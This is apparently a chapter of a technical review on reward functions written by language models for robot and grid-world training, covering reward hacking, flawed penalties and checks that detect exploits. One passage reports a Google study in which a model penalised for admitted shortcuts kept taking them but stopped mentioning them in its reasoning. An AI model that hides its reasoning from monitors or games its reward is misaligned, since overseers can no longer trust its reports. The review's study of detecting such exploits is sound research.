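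The form of a robot's task score determines whether it can have such errors. Forward speed has no fixed upper limit, so a policy that exploits a fault in the physics can outscore every policy that runs as intended. The cartwheeling Half-Cheetah is close to an example of this. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so on an easy task an exploit can at best tie with a real solution. But on a task where legitimate policies succeed 10% of the time, an exploit that passes the check every time would still score far higher.

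### A penalty that fades as the hand spins faster

Eureka's second ShadowHand reward contains a flawed spin penalty that survived selection. When the angular speed w is above 5, the penalty is exp(−10 × (w − 5)), which shrinks as w grows.

| Angular speed w | Penalty per step |
|---|---|
| 5 or less | 0 |
| 5.01 | 0.90 |
| 5.1 | 0.37 |
| 5.5 | 0.007 |
| 6 | 0.00005 |

The rotation term averaged 0.32 in the previous round, so at a speed just above 5 the hand could lose more reward than it earned for aligning the object. A policy can avoid this by keeping the speed below 5 or above about 5.5. GPT-4 had described the term as a way to encourage stable spinning.

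The task score nevertheless rose from 9.29 to 10.43, perhaps by luck. The penalty may also have made little difference, if the object's speed was rarely between 5 and 5.5. But the flaw may have helped the function get selected. The score counts how many targets the hand reaches in a row, and spinning fast doesn't lower it directly. A correctly written penalty, such as 0.1 × (w − 5), would have subtracted 0.3 from the reward per step at a speed of 8. If fast turns help the hand reach more targets before the episode ends, a candidate with the correct penalty might have scored lower than the faulty one and not been selected.

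The training statistics would not have made the fault obvious either. Ma and colleagues give GPT-4 the average of each term to two decimal places. At any speed above about 5.53, the penalty rounds to 0.00, as it does for a hand that never exceeds 5, so a policy that always spins much too fast would look the same as one that obeys the limit.

The published example ends with this function, so it does not show whether the penalty lasted into later rounds. Ma and colleagues also do not report any policy that spun fast to avoid it. The example is therefore evidence that a fault survived one round of selection, but not that a policy exploited it.

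### People who design rewards by trial and error

Human designers who revise their rewards make similar mistakes. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning an hour to train an agent in a small grid world. The agent has to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners. The participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry and thirsty.

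Most of the final rewards failed in at least some layouts. The correct behaviour was optimal under 25 of the 30 rewards when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but under only 14 when they were in opposite corners. One participant's reward gave 0.5 per step for being hungry but not thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward was to eat and drink as intended when the walk between the corners was short, but to stay hungry when it was long. The layout changed at random each time a participant trained a new agent, so someone who happened to get easy layouts could not have seen the fault.

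Booth and colleagues also tested for overfitting, here meaning tailoring a reward to one learning algorithm. They retrained agents on every reward the participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 participants in this analysis (68%), a reward they had discarded did much better than their final choice under at least one algorithm. In one case the discarded reward scored 138,092 and the final one scored 1,031.

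The 68% is hard to interpret because a person can easily meet this definition of overfitting by accident. Participants tried about four rewards each. If the three algorithms ranked rewards in unrelated ways, a reward picked at random from four would rank first under all three only 1 time in 64. The researchers counted only large differences, but many random choices would probably still have counted as overfitting.

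Their computer experiments give firmer evidence that a reward's quality depends on the learner. They ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents did at the task. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the first, with a correlation of 0.07.

This comparison applies to Eureka in that its loop trains every candidate with the same algorithm and settings, and so selects rewards that suit that setup. But a reward that fails under a different algorithm may be hard to learn from rather than exploitable. The rewards that worked only in easy layouts are a better parallel, because they gave agents an incentive to do the wrong thing under conditions the designer might not have tested. The evidence comes from a single grid world, and the participants adjusted four numbers instead of writing programs.

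BIRD measured how far the best generated reward in each round was from the benchmark's own reward, on a scale where 0 means both favour the same policies and about 0.7 means they are unrelated. On ten Meta-World tasks, the distance fell clearly between the first and last round in one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. The rewards were fairly close from the start, at about 0.2 to 0.3. Revision improved policies without bringing the reward closer to the benchmark's definition of the task. This fits the idea that rewards adapt to the learner, but the benchmark's reward is itself a hand-written proxy, so moving away from it is not necessarily a fault.

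### Shortcuts that went unmentioned

A clearer example of hidden behaviour becoming more common comes from Google, whose developers found that penalising shortcuts in training had affected the reasoning a language model writes before it answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small run of this kind, which was not part of any production model. According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

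Removing the admitted shortcuts could have raised that share without adding any silent ones, as in the example of the 100 rewards. That would explain the whole rise only if the total number of shortcuts had fallen by about 70%, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, the silent ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the same effect in earlier work: when developers include a monitor of the reasoning in the training signal, models can learn to hide their reasoning and keep cheating.

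This supports the strong conclusion for that kind of training, but reward code is written under different conditions. Google's penalty changed the model through repeated updates, so it could directly teach the model to leave things out. Eureka never trains GPT-4, the language model that writes its rewards. The only pressure comes from selection among a few dozen programs and from the text of the next prompt. In both settings, optimizing against one visible sign of a problem can remove the sign and leave the problem, but the figures from Google's run don't show how fast this would happen in a loop that revises rewards.

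### Objections

One objection, which holds for rare exploits, is that these loops try too few candidates for selection to matter much. If one reward in 1,000 has a certain hidden exploit, a search of 80 has only an 8% chance of including it. But for common flaws, 16 candidates are enough to produce most of the error that 80 would. The number of candidates also understates the amount of search, because each policy tries a huge number of actions during training and can find the exploit that way. The loop then only has to select the reward that led to it. Keeping the version of each policy that scored highest on its own generated reward adds to this pressure, though it was one of the design changes that helped most clearly in BIRD's tests.

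Eureka also trains a new policy from scratch for every candidate, so a trick that one policy learned does not pass directly to the next. This protects against accidents of a single run. But the reward code does pass on, and if it makes an exploit easy to learn, a new policy can learn it again. In DoorKey, the choice of reward explained most of the variation in success between runs, which suggests that new policies often repeat the same outcome. Some newer methods have given up this protection, so a learned trick can pass directly between policies. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a method called ROSKA starts each new policy from a blend of the previous best policy and a random one, and another called LaRes periodically restarts weaker agents from the best agent.

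The comparison with natural selection is also imperfect because a language model does not change code at random. It is given the task description, and it can correct a fault that has no effect on the score. Ma and colleagues give an example from training a humanoid to run. GPT-4 removed a term that had stayed at zero throughout training. In the next round, the term for posture had barely moved from 3.27 while the term for speed had risen above 200, so GPT-4 rescaled both. The task score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. Edits like these weaken the strong conclusion, since they make the code fit the task better even where the score does not favour the change.

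They depend, however, on what the feedback reveals. A dead term is easy to spot in the statistics, but a spin penalty that reads 0.00 looks like a success. GPT-4 wrote that penalty to help with the task, but the code did the opposite of what was intended. A more capable model would make fewer such mistakes. It might also be better at finding rewards that raise the score by any means, which is the reason the BIRD paper gives for expecting the gap between score and naturalness to widen.

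Finally, reward code is readable, unlike a reward learned by a neural network. A search may try 80 functions, but someone has to check only the one it selects, which is often shorter than a page. Reading is enough to find the fault in the spin penalty, so it is probably the most practical answer to the argument. But the loop does not require anyone to read the code. A reader also could not tell from the reward code alone whether Text2Reward's robot gained by holding on to its cube, because that depended on whether the simulator ended the episode after a success.

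## Detecting and preventing exploits

Reading reward code takes time, and a reader can miss faults that depend on the simulator. Several groups have therefore tried automatic checks, and the ones that need the least extra computation use numbers that training already produces.

### A warning based on return and success

In their revision loop, Wang and colleagues warn the language model of possible reward hacking when an agent's average return from the generated reward is above 0.5 but its success rate is below 0.2. This was the case for the agent that walked in circles in DoorKey.

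The warning threshold is 0.5 regardless of how much a competent attempt would earn. One DoorKey revision gave 0.5 for picking up the key and 0.5 for opening the door. An agent that does both but has not yet found the goal earns 1.0 and triggers the warning, although it is making progress. The one-shot reward for the sliding puck, however, is never positive, so no behaviour could trigger the warning.

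To see how much each warning mattered, Wang and colleagues removed them one at a time and reran the loop with three seeds:

| Warning removed | DoorKey 8×8 | KeyCorridor | UnlockPickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 71% | 21% |
| Reward hacking | 95% | 100% | 25% |
| Weak reward terms | 64% | 100% | 23% |
| Stalled learning | 97% | 18% | 23% |

Success in KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100% without the reward hacking warning. The researchers suggest that false alarms had led to unnecessary rewrites that made the reward worse. The loop rewrites any function with a success rate below 95%, with or without a warning, so the harm would have to come from the warning's advice. For example, a false alarm could lead the model to delete a bonus that was working.

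The last row of the table shows that with only three seeds, large differences in success can arise by chance. The warning about stalled learning can appear only after more than 1,000 episodes of training, and these trial runs lasted 500, so removing it could not have affected them. Success in KeyCorridor still fell by 53 points. The 29-point rise could be chance too. Wang and colleagues kept the reward hacking warning partly as a safeguard in UnlockPickup, but success there was slightly higher without it.

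They also varied the thresholds, with up to five seeds each. Raising the return threshold from 0.3 to 1.0 increased success in DoorKey from 80% to 99% but reduced it in KeyCorridor from 74% to 48%. Changing the threshold for the inactive warning moved the averages by similar amounts, so these results don't favour any particular value. Lengthening the trial runs from 500 to 800 episodes looked more promising, with success in KeyCorridor rising from 40% to 100%, again with three seeds.

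The clearest false alarms occurred in the two simulated running tasks. These tasks have no success test, so the program recorded every episode as a failure even though returns were around 2,000. The warning appeared in every round, and the model responded by removing useful reward terms. The effect on the final policies is unclear. Half-Cheetah's average return was 2,040 with the faulty warning and 2,190 with one-shot rewards, but the one-legged hopper did slightly better with the warning (525 compared with 485). Returns varied widely between seeds in both tasks.

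Wang and colleagues then replaced the rule for these tasks with one based on the trend in returns. It compares the two halves of a trial run and warns if the average return in the second half is less than 90% of the average in the first, or differs from it by less than 5%. They also gave the model new advice on rewards for running. The false alarms stopped, but the final returns of 2,215 for Half-Cheetah and 472 for the hopper were not clearly better than those from one-shot rewards. The new rule also no longer checks for exploits. An agent learning one usually earns more over time, so it would trigger neither warning.

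### Correlation between return and success

The correlation between return and success, which the student project on the sliding puck measured, avoids the fixed threshold. Because success is either 0 or 1, it can be written as

r = √(p(1 − p)) × (average return of successes − average return of failures) / σ

where p is the success rate and σ is the standard deviation of all the returns. A negative value means that failures earn more than successes on average, which is a strong warning sign. A value near zero means that return barely distinguishes the two. The one-shot puck reward had a correlation of 0.28 at 14% success, so its successes earned only about 0.8 standard deviations more than its failures.

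The correlation is undefined when a policy always fails, because there are no successes to compare with. This happened in two of the project's settings, where success fell to 0%. The test would therefore miss an agent that exploits its reward in every episode and never succeeds. The correlation can also be perfect when failures earn nearly as much as successes, as the earlier hovering example showed.

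The correlation between reward and success depends on the success rate. Suppose the correlation is 0.96 when a policy succeeds 52% of the time. If the success rate rose to 93% while the gap in reward between successes and failures and the spread within each group stayed the same, the correlation would fall to about 0.87. A lower correlation therefore does not always mean the reward is worse.

### Three attempts at prevention

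The same project tried three ways to make exploits harder. The table shows the results for FetchPickAndPlace, a task in which a robot arm carries an object to a target. The last two columns give the share of steps in which the robot's action was too large or changed too abruptly.

| Method | Success | Correlation | Large actions | Abrupt changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised reward alone | 52% | 0.96 | 15.5% | 24.4% |
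| Minimum of three rewards | 4% | 0.97 | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Physics penalties | 3% | 0.99 | 59.2% | 0.1% |
| Staying close to a reference policy | 93% | 0.72 | 23.3% | 57.5% |

**Minimum of three rewards.** GPT-4o wrote three reward functions independently, and the agent received the lowest of their values at each step:

r = min(r₁, r₂, r₃)

When the reward is the minimum of three reward functions, an exploit is rewarded only if all three functions reward it. But taking the minimum also removes guidance. Suppose one function gives more reward as the gripper approaches the object, while another gives 0 until the object leaves the table. The minimum stays at 0 throughout the approach, so an untrained robot gets no signal that it is getting closer.

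The functions also need comparable scales. If one is always negative and the others are always positive, the minimum is always the negative one, and the other two offer no protection. The method also does not help when all three share a fault, which is quite possible when the same model writes them from the same prompt.

**Physics penalties.** This method subtracts a penalty whenever a measured quantity v, such as the size of an action or the speed of the object, exceeds its limit τ:

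r = r_generated − λ × Σ max(0, v − τ)²

The sum covers all the limited quantities, and λ sets the strength of the penalties. With λ = 1, exceeding a limit by 0.5 reduces the reward by 0.25 per step. If being 10 cm closer to the target adds 0.1 per step, a robot that can move only clumsily gets more reward by staying still, so it may never learn to move well. The success rate was 27% with λ = 0.1 and 3% with λ = 1 or 10.

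The penalties nearly eliminated abrupt changes, but large actions became almost four times as common even though the penalties covered those too. The robot may have settled on a large, constant action, which involves no abrupt change.

**A reference policy.** The third method trains a reference policy on the task's own sparse reward and then penalizes the new policy for departing from it. The new policy π maximizes

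expected return − β × D(π ‖ π_ref)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ. In a given state, it equals the sum of π(a) × log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) over the possible actions a. If the new policy always takes an action that the reference takes 1% of the time, D is log 100, or about 4.6. The penalty is then 0.046 with β = 0.01 and 4.6 with β = 1. An exploit that relies on unusual behaviour gives a net gain only if its extra reward exceeds this penalty.

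With a penalty weight of β = 0.01, success rose to 93%, but abrupt changes more than doubled. Success fell to 17% with β = 0.1 and 4% with β = 1. A strong penalty should make the new policy resemble the reference, so success probably fell to 4% either because the reference policy rarely succeeded or because the penalty disrupted training. The project doesn't report the reference policy's success rate or the variation between training runs, so it's unclear what caused the improvement at β = 0.01.

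The methods reduced success less on the sliding-puck task. The success rate was 64% with the revised reward alone, compared with 52% for the minimum, 62% for physics penalties with λ = 1 and 58% for the reference policy with β = 0.01. The penalties may discourage the repeated contact and corrections involved in lifting an object more than the single hit involved in sliding a puck.

A reward can be hard to exploit and still be useless for training. In the extreme case, a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise correlates perfectly with success, but an untrained robot arm may never receive it. Correlation measures whether successes earn more than failures, but not whether small improvements earn more than no improvement, which learning also requires.

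None of these results directly shows that a method prevented an exploit. In FetchPickAndPlace, the revised reward already had a correlation of 0.96, so there may have been few exploits to prevent.

### Checking code before training

Designers can also test reward code before any agent trains on it. Wang and colleagues run each function on dummy inputs in a restricted environment and allow up to three retries after an error. In their tests with the fuller prompt, these checks rejected 29 attempts by DeepSeek V4 Pro. The program could not extract a function from 14 responses, 11 functions tried to import a forbidden library, three returned the wrong kind of result, and one used an undefined name.

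Cardenoso and Caarls use basic unit tests to check that the code runs and that its output has the right type and shape. A stricter check could compare every action number and variable with the documented interface. None of these checks tests whether the reward is sensible, so DoorKey's bonus for walking forward would pass them all.

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares the generated functions with each other. A language model writes 16 rewards, and the system gives each term an uncertainty score. The score is higher when fewer of the other samples contain a similar term. The system then trains on only one function from each group of near-identical ones. This saves computing time, but it doesn't identify faults. If most samples contained the same faulty term, that term would get a low uncertainty score. Rare terms can also be useful. Removing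 a rare penalty on spinning lowered the score on the object-turning ShadowHand task.

A more informative unit test gives the reward function states whose correct order is known. For a term about orientation, an object that matches its target should score higher than one that is half a turn away. Yang and colleagues print a ShadowHand reward that would fail this test. The code calculates the rotation that remains between the object and the target as a quaternion, and then sets

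orientation term = 1 − |first number of the quaternion|

According to a comment in the code, this first number is the cosine of half the remaining angle. If so, the term is backwards, because that cosine is 1 when the object is aligned. If the simulator puts the cosine last, the first number instead describes rotation about the x-axis. The test needs four states:

| Object's orientation | Term if the cosine comes first | Term if the cosine comes last |
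|---|---|---|
| Matches the target | 0 | 1 |
| Half a turn away about the x-axis | 1 | 0 |
| Half a turn away about the y-axis | 1 | 1 |
| Half a turn away about the z-axis | 1 | 1 |

The aligned object should have the highest value in each column, but it has the lowest in one and ties with two wrong orientations in the other. The code therefore fails whichever order is used, so the tester doesn't need to know the order in advance. The choice of states matters, though, because the code would pass a test with only the x-axis rotation if the cosine comes last.

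The training statistics for this reward are consistent with the fault. The orientation term averaged 0.58 and hardly changed during training. Random orientations would give 1 − 4/(3π), which is also about 0.58. Comparing a term's average with its value in random states is an easy check that can reveal problems the average alone would not.

The same function rewards spinning at 0.3 times the object's average angular speed, with no upper limit. This term rose from 2.10 to 5.09 during training, while the success rate ended at 0.02. A second unit test would catch the problem by comparing the rewards for an aligned, motionless object and a misaligned one spinning at the speed the policy reached, which earns several times as much. The policy seems to be exploiting this term, but the other candidates listed for that round also ended with success rates of 0.05 or less, so the hand may not have learned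 the task yet.

A test should also include an aligned object whose quaternion has the opposite sign to the target's, which would have exposed the sign faults in Eureka's ShadowHand rewards. Yang and colleagues print two more rewards, and only the first handles this case correctly. It calculates the angle as arccos(2d² − 1), where d is the dot product of the two quaternions. The second, a later revision, uses exp(−‖q − g‖), where q and g are the object's and the target's quaternions. It gives an aligned object 1.00 if the signs match and 0.14 if they don't, which is less than the 0.24 it gives an object half a turn away.

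Yet the faulty revision had a higher normalised score, 1.58 compared with 0.93, both measured before the system tuned the weights. The revision also added a reward for spinning, which may have helped, and the simulator may rarely produce mismatched signs. A failed unit test is therefore a reason to fix the code, but it doesn't prove that a policy trained on that code will do badly.

### Comparing whole trajectories

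Tests on single states miss bonuses that add up over time. In DoorKey, a step into the goal earns far more than a step forward, so the circling agent's reward would pass such a test. Detecting the problem requires testing the reward over complete episodes.

CARD, the system described in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, stores episodes from earlier training and labels each one as a success or a failure. When the language model revises the reward, CARD recalculates the rewards of the stored episodes with the new code. The revision passes if successes have a higher average reward per step than failures at least 80% of the time. If the revision fails, CARD skips training and sends the model the result with the details of two episodes.

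The test would catch the Lift Cube reward that gave a failed episode a higher return than a successful one. The failed episode also earned more per step, about −0.2 compared with about −1.6 for the successful one.

But averaging per step hides the advantage of a longer episode. CARD does this because successful episodes often end early, and a total would favour failures merely for lasting longer. In DoorKey, that is exactly how the exploit works:

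| Behaviour | Steps | Total reward | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going straight to the goal | 18 | 1.2 | 0.067 |
| Circling a 2×2 block | 640 | 6.4 | 0.010 |

Circling earns about five times as much in total, but the direct route earns nearly seven times as much per step, so the reward passes CARD's test. CARD's printed formula also discounts later rewards, which further lowers the per-step average of long episodes. The agent maximizes discounted totals, so a designer could catch the exploit by comparing those too. By that measure, a slightly wider circle earns more than going to the goal. Potential-based shaping would prevent the exploit without a test.

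In CARD's door-unlocking task, the first revision had no effect. After feedback from the trajectory test, the language model removed the term for the lock's rotation, which may have rewarded the lock for staying still, and added a bonus of 10 for completing the task. The success rate then rose sharply. Performance on three tasks also dropped when the researchers removed this kind of feedback. However, performance on two of CARD's tasks fell considerably after a third round of revision.

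Testing a new reward on stored episodes can miss exploits that the reward creates, because those episodes contain only behaviour that earlier policies produced. The test also needs at least one successful episode. Designers could write some bad episodes by hand, such as circling, hovering beside the target, or dropping an object and picking it up again.

### Learning reward code from demonstrations

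Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, generate bad examples automatically. Their system gives a language model states from expert demonstrations and from a randomly acting agent, but no description of the task. The model writes reward code that should give the expert states high values and the others low ones. The system measures this with

fitness = average of log D over expert states + average of log(1 − D) over other states

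where D is a number between 0 and 1 that increases with the reward. The language model then sees states that the current code scores badly and revises the code. Each of these states works like a unit test that nobody had to write.

The system can then train an agent on the best reward and add everything the agent does to the bad examples. If the agent has found an exploit, the next version of the code has to give that behaviour a low value. Sapora and colleagues did this up to ten times for simulated running robots. Once the agent succeeds, however, its good behaviour also counts as a bad example.

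They did not use this step in their grid worlds, where eight demonstrations per task were enough for the generated rewards to separate expert states from the others perfectly, including in episodes the model had not seen. But perfect separation did not always produce a good reward. In a task where the agent had to open the door that matched a key, agents succeeded 35% of the time with the generated reward and 79% with the true one.

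In a task where the agent had to open two doors in a set order, the generated code often ignored the order. Only the last state of each demonstration counted as a good example, and two open doors can look the same whichever opened first. A random agent would also rarely open both in the wrong order, so little in the data showed that the order mattered. In another task, the code sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping two balls without checking where they landed. Sapora and colleagues write that a suitable bad example would fix both errors.

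GRACE's printed reward for the one-legged hopper contains a mistake that a unit test would catch. The code comments describe a bonus when either of two observations is negative and a penalty when it is positive. But the bonus is written as 2 × min(0, x), which is negative when x is negative. Together, the bonus and penalty for each observation subtract 2|x|, so they favour values near zero. Hopper policies trained on GRACE's rewards still averaged returns of 2,143, close to the 2,212 from the benchmark's own reward.

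Demonstrations can reveal requirements missing from the success check, such as keeping the torso off the ground. The other checks that use success labels cannot, because they count any policy that passes the faulty check as a success. The warning rule therefore does not trigger, and CARD's test requires the reward to favour that policy. Finding such faults takes separate evidence, such as human review of videos or a trial on a real robot.

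| Check | Exploits it can detect | Exploits it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| High return with low success | Repeated bonuses collected by an agent that rarely succeeds | Exploits in agents that succeed at least 20% of the time, or under rewards that are always negative |
| Correlation of return and success | Failures that earn as much as successes | Exploits in every episode, and failures that earn only slightly less than successes |
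| Interface checks | Exploits caused by wrong action numbers or undocumented variables | Faulty rewards written in valid code |
| Unit tests on single states | Reversed signs, wrong orientations and unlimited bonuses | Bonuses that add up over time, and states nobody thought to test |
| CARD's trajectory test | Failures that earn more per step than successes | Exploits that pay by prolonging the episode, and behaviour missing from stored episodes |
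| GRACE's comparison with demonstrations | Behaviour that differs from the expert's in the recorded states | Differences the examples don't show, such as the order of two doors |
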